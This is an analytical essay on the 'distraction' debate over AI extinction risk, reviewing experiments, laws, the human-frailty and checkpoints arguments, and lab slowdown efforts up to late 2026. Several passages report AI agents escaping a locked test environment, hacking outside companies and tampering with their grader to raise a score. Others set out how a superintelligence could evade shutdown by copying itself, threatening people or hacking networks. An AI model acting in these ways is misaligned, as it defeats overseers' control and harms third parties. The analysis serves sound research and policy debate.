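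In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

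The table shows how far the existential headlines moved the ratings. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the values upward.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
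|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability of causing existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
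| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first study, more capable of causing immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in the larger third study, though that study differed in having no British participants and in asking people to rate every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi fairly report no "consistent evidence" of distraction in their text, but their title makes a stronger claim.

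People in every group in the third study also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, so the public did not seem preoccupied with extinction.

The experiments show that five headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least for the next few minutes, but they can't show what months of coverage would do. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly without choosing between them. The Distraction Argument is mostly about institutions that do have to choose, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. Legislative committees have limited time for hearings, foundations have limited money, and an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about facial recognition.

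### Laws since 2024

Part of the policy evidence went out of date almost at once. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the month in which Swoboda and colleagues posted their preprint. This immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements, including a duty on leading companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days later, Trump issued another order directing advisers to look for anything done under the Biden order that might obstruct the new policy of "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The Biden order had dealt with both present harms and the most powerful models, so revoking it set back efforts on both, and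 the revocation had nothing to do with too much concern about extinction.

State politicians in the US now legislate with more dangerous AI in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will put similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report incidents. The fourth effect therefore looks more real than it did just after Newsom's veto.

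But California has also kept passing laws on present harms. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on 10 September 2026. One limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported that bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies want to talk only about the future.

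More laws followed on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Employers may no longer rely on AI alone to discipline or fire someone, and developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce bias. Gene synthesis companies must verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out, which bears on the risk of extinction through bioweapons. The passage of these laws together suggests that a legislature can work on present harms and extinction risk in the same session. But California is only one state, and its laws don't show how many more it might have passed on present harms without talk of extinction.

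The critics have a better example in Washington. ABC News, in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), reported Trump's announcement that top tech leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, while industry leaders were warning about the technology's risks. This fits the second effect, in which executives who warn of danger end up regulating themselves. It is unclear whether the warnings helped bring about the accord, because Trump had been removing AI rules since the first day of his new term.

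### The argument restated

Two papers from late 2025 tried to strengthen the argument. One is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and accept that work on present and future risks could in theory help each other. They object to how longtermists set priorities, which is by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value.

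Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the project saves 8,000 lives on average. If a quadrillion future people count as well, it saves a billion, far more than any hospital could. The calculation does not include rights or dignity. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks conflict because "one framework is designed to override the other".

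This is a better reason to expect competition than anything in the reconstruction. But it works only against people who reason this way, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that many who worry about existential risk also care about present harms. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, as Hubinger does, also doesn't need to count future generations to justify the worry, because a 10% chance of everyone now alive dying amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

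Loi and colleagues also cite evidence about funding and influence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its fellowship program placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows influence, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting biased algorithms. A funder worried about extinction might just as easily have spent it on preventing pandemics.

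El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi separates observable risks, such as job losses, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and claims that confusing them has three observable consequences: money and policy attention go to the wrong problems, dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy rules by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

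El Louadi measures none of the three. The paper illustrates the first with a chart in which annual spending on AI research and development rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on a standard knowledge test shrink. That spending goes to building AI, so the chart can't show that governments or foundations spend too much on preventing extinction. El Louadi does supply the missing premise, by arguing that the record up to November 2025 shows no sign of an intelligence explosion or of lethal misalignment. Most of the paper's case depends on that claim, and the distraction argument adds little.

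### Motives and the burden of proof

Gebru and the *Nature* editors were also suspicious of motives. The editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". Alexander considers three versions of this charge: that companies want to make their product seem powerful, to keep near-term harms out of the newspapers, or to get the government to ban their smaller rivals. He thinks all three are clearly false. Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in tech and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

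This is a strong reply to Gebru, but it doesn't answer the reconstructed argument, which is about the effects of extinction warnings, and these take up the same amount of news coverage whether they are sincere or cynical.

Other critics objected to the editorial's dismissal of the risk itself. Price and Connelly (2023) responded within a month in *Nature and the Machines*. Price (2024) developed the response in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophe of one in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights,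 as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. People who want to dismiss the danger therefore have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to discuss it, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to meet it.

Loi and colleagues would object that nobody knows the probabilities, because surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgments about something unprecedented, whereas the chance of heads can be measured by tossing coins many times. Price replies that risk management nearly always has to use rough figures. Nobody had run large trials on the shuttle's seals in freezing weather either, and the engineers who advised against the launch were right. Price also considers the worry that such a rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster, and answers that experts give probabilities for an AI catastrophe that are far from tiny.

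The rule is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't determine how much of the discussion extinction should take up. Price wants the same people to deal with near and distant risks together, partly because money and time are limited. *Nature*'s editors could accept all this and still complain that the press gave extinction too much space in 2023, but they would first have to say how likely they think extinction is.

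## The arguments from human frailty and from checkpoints for intervention

Critics who think extinction gets too much attention could use either of the two remaining arguments to claim that people can keep the danger small without giving it special study. The Argument from Human Frailty is that people can do this by working on their own familiar failings, while the Checkpoints Argument is that they can stop a dangerous machine at one of several points along the way.

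### The case from human failings

Swoboda and colleagues define human frailties as the limits people have because of their typical attributes. Some are physical, such as limited strength, stamina and perception. Others are mental, such as bias, forgetfulness and gaps in knowledge, or moral, such as selfishness and recklessness. Organizations and communities have collective frailties too. Any of these can affect how people design, use or regulate an AI system. A designer may be careless about training data, a user may trust the system too much, and a legislator may put their party's interests before the public's.

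Many of the experts the authors cite thought AI was dangerous mainly in combination with these limits. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Boudreaux, an expert at RAND, described a slow-moving disaster in which existing problems get worse. Others worried about systems that follow the instructions people gave them rather than the ones people should have given.

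This last worry is the Midas problem, the starting point of the authors' own account of misalignment. A takeover by a superintelligent system could therefore result from human frailty, and tracing the danger to frailty doesn't make a takeover less likely.

Leaving out an intermediate step, the argument runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
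3. People have reasons unrelated to extinction to reduce those frailties.
4. If people can reduce the risk this way and have other reasons to do it, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last premise the most doubtful. Having one good remedy is not a reason to do without another, and anyone who claims that society lacks the resources for both would have to show it. Work on frailty might also depend on work on extreme scenarios, because researchers may need to study how a takeover could happen before they know which failings would contribute to it.

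The premise about other reasons is weaker than it looks, because a company can have a reason to do something without having a reason to do enough of it. It has commercial reasons to fix a chatbot that insults customers, but much weaker reasons to find out whether a model would resist being shut down, unless it is worried about losing control.

It also doesn't follow that reducing frailty reduces the risk just because frailty is necessary for it. Fire needs oxygen, but slightly less oxygen won't put a fire out. Swoboda and co-authors don't challenge this step directly, but they doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. They cite research arguing that humans can't adequately monitor highly capable AI, and point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. From this they suggest that more drastic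 steps may be necessary. But the disagreement is a better reason for hedging than for drastic action, because it doesn't show which camp is wrong.

Another difficulty is that people usually correct their failings by learning from accidents. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. The authors argue that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

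### The dilemma over what counts as frailty

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that every existential risk from AI requires human frailty. In one of their examples, blameless researchers produce separate results that are dangerous in combination. In another, AI systems do part of the research, so no person makes the decisive mistake.

The defender can reply that careless combination or delegation is itself a human failing, but this reply faces a dilemma. If every harm from technology counts as a result of human frailty when traced back far enough, then "reduce human frailty" means little more than "prevent harm", and the argument is trivial. If the defender instead names specific failings, somebody has to find out which ones could lead to extinction, and that may take exactly the research the defender considers unnecessary.

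Broadening the definition of frailty makes the argument's conclusion much harder to reach, because work on takeover scenarios then becomes one kind of work on frailty. It doesn't refute the argument by itself, since a trivially true premise is still true. The paper's own definition is broad enough to include a designer's failure to align a system with human values, so a researcher trying to align a superintelligence is already doing the kind of work the argument is meant to support.

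The other half of the dilemma is less secure, because some dangerous failings are obvious without any theory of superintelligence. An incident in July 2026 involved both obvious and less obvious failings. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The weak containment was an ordinary engineering failure that any security team would want to fix.

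But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents also attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Better security wouldn't explain this behavior, so researchers have to study what goals AI systems acquire in training, which is the subject of the misalignment scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues grant that people can reduce many serious risks from AI by addressing familiar human limits, and that recognizing this could encourage effective regulation. Someone can accept this and still reject the argument's conclusion. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make them very small, but he still wants more work on loss of control.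 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. This is a version of Swoboda and colleagues' doubt about curing human failings.

### Five chances to stop

The Checkpoints Argument has three main sources. The first is Pinker's advice in *Enlightenment Now* about an imaginary computer that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof". The second is Schmidt's response to an extinction scenario in 2016. He asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that people would then turn the computers off. When Schmidt called AI an existential risk in 2023, he was thinking mostly of malicious use, so he may still hold this view. The third and most detailed source is a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*.

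From these, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct five checkpoints that humanity would have to pass before a superintelligence could threaten it:

- People build a superintelligent AI.
- They give up control over the resources it needs to exist and function.
- They develop a fully automated economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down once it begins to pose a threat.

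At each checkpoint, people have a chance to "prevent or mitigate" the risk. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

This doesn't follow. Lowering the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% mitigates the risk, but extinction could still happen. People can also have an opportunity to intervene and fail, as goalkeepers do with most penalties. Swoboda and colleagues don't make this criticism. A defender could repair the argument by adding that people would be able to stop the threat at one or more of the checkpoints, but would then have to say which.

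Swoboda and co-authors separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the other four checkpoints, which come after it exists, and they think people would probably fail at all four. A superintelligence could get resources without anyone handing them over by making money on the financial markets. It could shape public opinion or impersonate people. It could break into military networks through software flaws that nobody else knows about. To avoid being switched off, it could store copies of itself in many places, become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause widespread disruption, or threaten to do damage if anyone tried.

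The four later checkpoints also protect people less than four independent checkpoints would. If each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the machine, it would get past all four one time in sixteen. But a machine that can outwit people at one checkpoint can probably outwit them at the others, so its chance of getting past all four would be closer to one in two.

However, much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. A skeptic who accepts Bostrom's definition has already granted that the machine would have nearly every advantage, including in planning and persuasion. The definition doesn't show that people will build such a system, or that nobody will notice one developing.

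A machine that makes a fortune by trading can order computer chips, but it still needs people to run the mines and factories that produce them. It can also learn about the world only by observation and experiment, as Pinker objects in the letter that Alexander answered. Most of the paper's examples of independence involve people who are helping the machine without knowing it.

The paper's division of the checkpoints is also questionable. Governments can refuse to build autonomous weapons long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and companies can keep people in charge of power stations. The reply about superhuman hacking doesn't address those earlier decisions, since a machine can't hack into a weapon that was never built.

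Swoboda and colleagues call the decision whether to build a superintelligence a more promising checkpoint, but they see two obstacles. First, people might not recognize that they are about to build something dangerous. AI models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and the tools researchers use to study a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Second, even if some people recognize the danger, everyone able to build the system has to cooperate, while competition rewards companies that play the danger down.

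### Are the checkpoints brakes or warnings?

In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more modest claim than the one Swoboda and colleagues refute. Richards and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will emerge, then ask how it could wipe people out. One species may drive another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these at present, they argue. It depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. It might decide that people are superfluous only once machines run everything from mining to chip-making.

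Richards and colleagues describe their checkpoints as "red flags" that would help show when the risk is becoming more pressing and may need to be a priority. They also call them checkpoints "for human intervention", so the reconstruction has some basis in the text. But they say they argue "only" that extinction by superintelligence shouldn't be a global priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They call such an extinction extremely unlikely but not impossible, and they support some research on it.

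Their argument is therefore mostly about timing. Extinction would require large and visible changes to the economy or to weapons, those changes haven't happened, and people can give the problem more attention if they do. To refute this, a critic has to show that the warnings might come too late or that people might not recognize them, not just that a superintelligence would get past human defenses. Swoboda and colleagues argue that people might not recognize the warnings, but only for the decision to build a superintelligence.

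Events since 2023 suggest that the list of red flags is too short. Most of the flags are physical, such as automated mines and autonomous weapons, while the events that have caused alarm in 2026 have involved software. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and the OpenAI agents broke into other companies in July. Someone watching only for an automated economy would have missed both. Richards and colleagues could reply that a machine that can't maintain its own hardware is still far from being able to do without people. But a red flag also has to appear early enough for people to agree on a response and carry it out, and Richards and colleagues don't estimate how long that would take.

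They do consider a machine that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose investing in AI literacy and in tools against manipulation, much as organizations already train staff to spot phishing emails. This may work against present systems, but it is a poor answer to a machine assumed to be better than people at almost any cognitive task. They end the essay by suggesting that work on today's problems may also prevent extinction, which is close to the Argument from Human Frailty.

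### Cooperation since the 2023 pause letter

Swoboda and colleagues point out that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause was an attempt to use a checkpoint. They report that "not a single lab" joined the pause and that companies went on to release more powerful models. They argue that if labs couldn't agree to pause when the economic benefits were still limited, there is no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes are highest.

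Amodei, whose company was among those that didn't pause, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is convenient for him, but it is a reason not to treat the labs' response in 2023 as a reliable guide to what they would do later.

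By the summer of 2026, AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The July break-ins led OpenAI to pause its model training. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

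The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They don't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

The signatories also say they haven't stopped because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that carries on can take the lead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't, so each lab does better by carrying on, even if both would prefer to slow down together. Humanity as a whole may have the ability that the Checkpoints Argument attributes to it, even though no single company does. Pinker's "don't build one" is good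 advice, but it works only if everyone able to build one follows it.

This also undermines an inference in the *Noema* essay. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers would reject a halt to research or nuclear-style controls, and took this as a sign that these researchers think extinction is unlikely. Researchers could also keep working because they expect their competitors to.

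*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development on the morning of 12 September, after Coxon's resignation, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had publicly endorsed the general idea by evening. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor.

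Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Outside evaluators matter because a prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when each side can check what the other is doing. But Amodei also says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also name profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles.

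No binding slowdown had followed by early December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the White House accord with AI companies as "nonbinding". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have set dates under the accord. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

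Anthropic has gone somewhat further on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

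Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Still, individual labs have now interrupted or delayed training, which none did in response to the 2023 letter. Many of the people building these systems also publicly acknowledge the danger, so recognizing it looks like less of an obstacle than Swoboda and colleagues expected. Their doubts about cooperation have held up better, since companies can abandon every step taken so far whenever they like.
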